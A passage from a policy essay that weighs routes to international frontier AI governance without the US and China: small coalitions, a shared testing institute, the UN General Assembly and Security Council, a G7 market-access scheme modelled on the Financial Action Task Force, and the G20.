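Leaders issued the Call for Control in September. The text, published by the President of Finland, asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Kratsios offered American financing and a new volunteer corps to help developing countries use AI in public services, but nothing in his speech would help them test it.

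Twenty governments could fund a shared testing institute by paying £5 million each. The total would match the £100 million that Britain first committed in 2023 to the task force that became AISI. Money would not guarantee access to developers' models, though. Developers cooperate with AISI partly because it has skilled staff and because they want good relations with the British government. A shared institute would have more influence if its members made testing a condition of selling to them.

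### Small groups of willing states

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argues that progress is more likely in smaller groups. The summits have taken on too many participants and subjects, so safety now competes with promises to spread AI faster. Smaller groups of experts or neighbouring countries could develop and test a solution, then use a large meeting to spread it. Chatham House suggests that scientists should lead some of these groups, because rival governments may trust their findings more. It also suggests that countries such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland could promote the results.

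This is good advice for coordination problems. A few competent institutes can work out how to test an agent, and others can adopt the method if it is useful. The testing network already works this way.

The argument for starting with a small group of countries is less convincing for limits on risk. Chatham House itself calls a global agreement without the US and China a "non-starter", and a solution that works among ten willing countries may not work once an unwilling one has to accept it. Small groups also don't necessarily write stronger texts. Only nine countries had joined the Paris Call by 10 November, yet its clause on outside testing still has many exceptions.

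Which countries sign matters as much as how many do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, points out that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had stayed out of the September call. The UK, France and Japan signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, but Germany, Spain and Singapore, which had backed the September text, were not on the November list. The supporters of both texts have only two overlapping declarations for now, but they would have considerable influence over companies if they agreed on one rule for access to their markets.

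Chatham House also recommends preparing for a crisis, since effective governance may not exist before one arrives. A small group could prepare without anyone's permission by deciding how its members would share information and which systems they would shut off.

### The United Nations

The UN includes nearly every country, so it is the obvious place for those without AI companies to be heard. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the US voting against. Kratsios complained a few days later that the dialogue maintains "a general atmosphere of fear".

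The Assembly can therefore go ahead without the US. A respected scientific panel could give smaller countries an independent account of the risks, much as the UN's climate panel does. But the Geneva meeting was for exchanging views and had no power to adopt rules, and even a unanimous Assembly resolution on AI would only be a recommendation.

The Security Council, which met on AI on 23 September, has much more power than the Assembly because it can impose duties on every UN member at once. Resolution 1540, which it passed in 2004, requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to regulate frontier developers. But the two leading powers, the US and China, could each veto it, as could Russia, France and the UK, whereas no state has a veto in the Assembly.

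Two months later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A deadline may help, although the ministers in Seoul also had one and missed it. Guterres cannot require any government to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the framework for nearly all of the year he proposed.

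### The G7 and the G20

The G7 has turned a small agreement into a wide one before. In 1989 it created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The task force reviews countries' rules and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks wary of doing business there. More than 200 jurisdictions now commit to its standards, although the standards are not a treaty. Trager and colleagues draw on this example for their certification plan.

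The US was a founding member of that task force, and much of the pressure came from the importance of American banks and the dollar. A similar plan for AI would start without American support. The combined economy of the other G7 members and the rest of the EU is about as large as that of the US, so they could still set conditions that most companies would find hard to ignore. But they would have to be willing to lose access to some leading models and face American retaliation.

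| Route | What it could settle without the US and China | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Test methods, a shared institute, plans for a crisis, conditions for selling to members | Limits on training elsewhere |
| UN General Assembly | A common scientific assessment, help for countries that cannot test | Binding duties |
| UN Security Council | Nothing that either opposes | Binding duties |
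| G7 members other than the US | A common reporting form, joint rules for market access | A limit on models that developers never sell to them |

The G20, which includes both the US and China, is another possible forum. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could limit an agreement to what it already accepts. On present evidence, both would accept a common form for reporting incidents and perhaps some test methods, but not a shared limit on risk.
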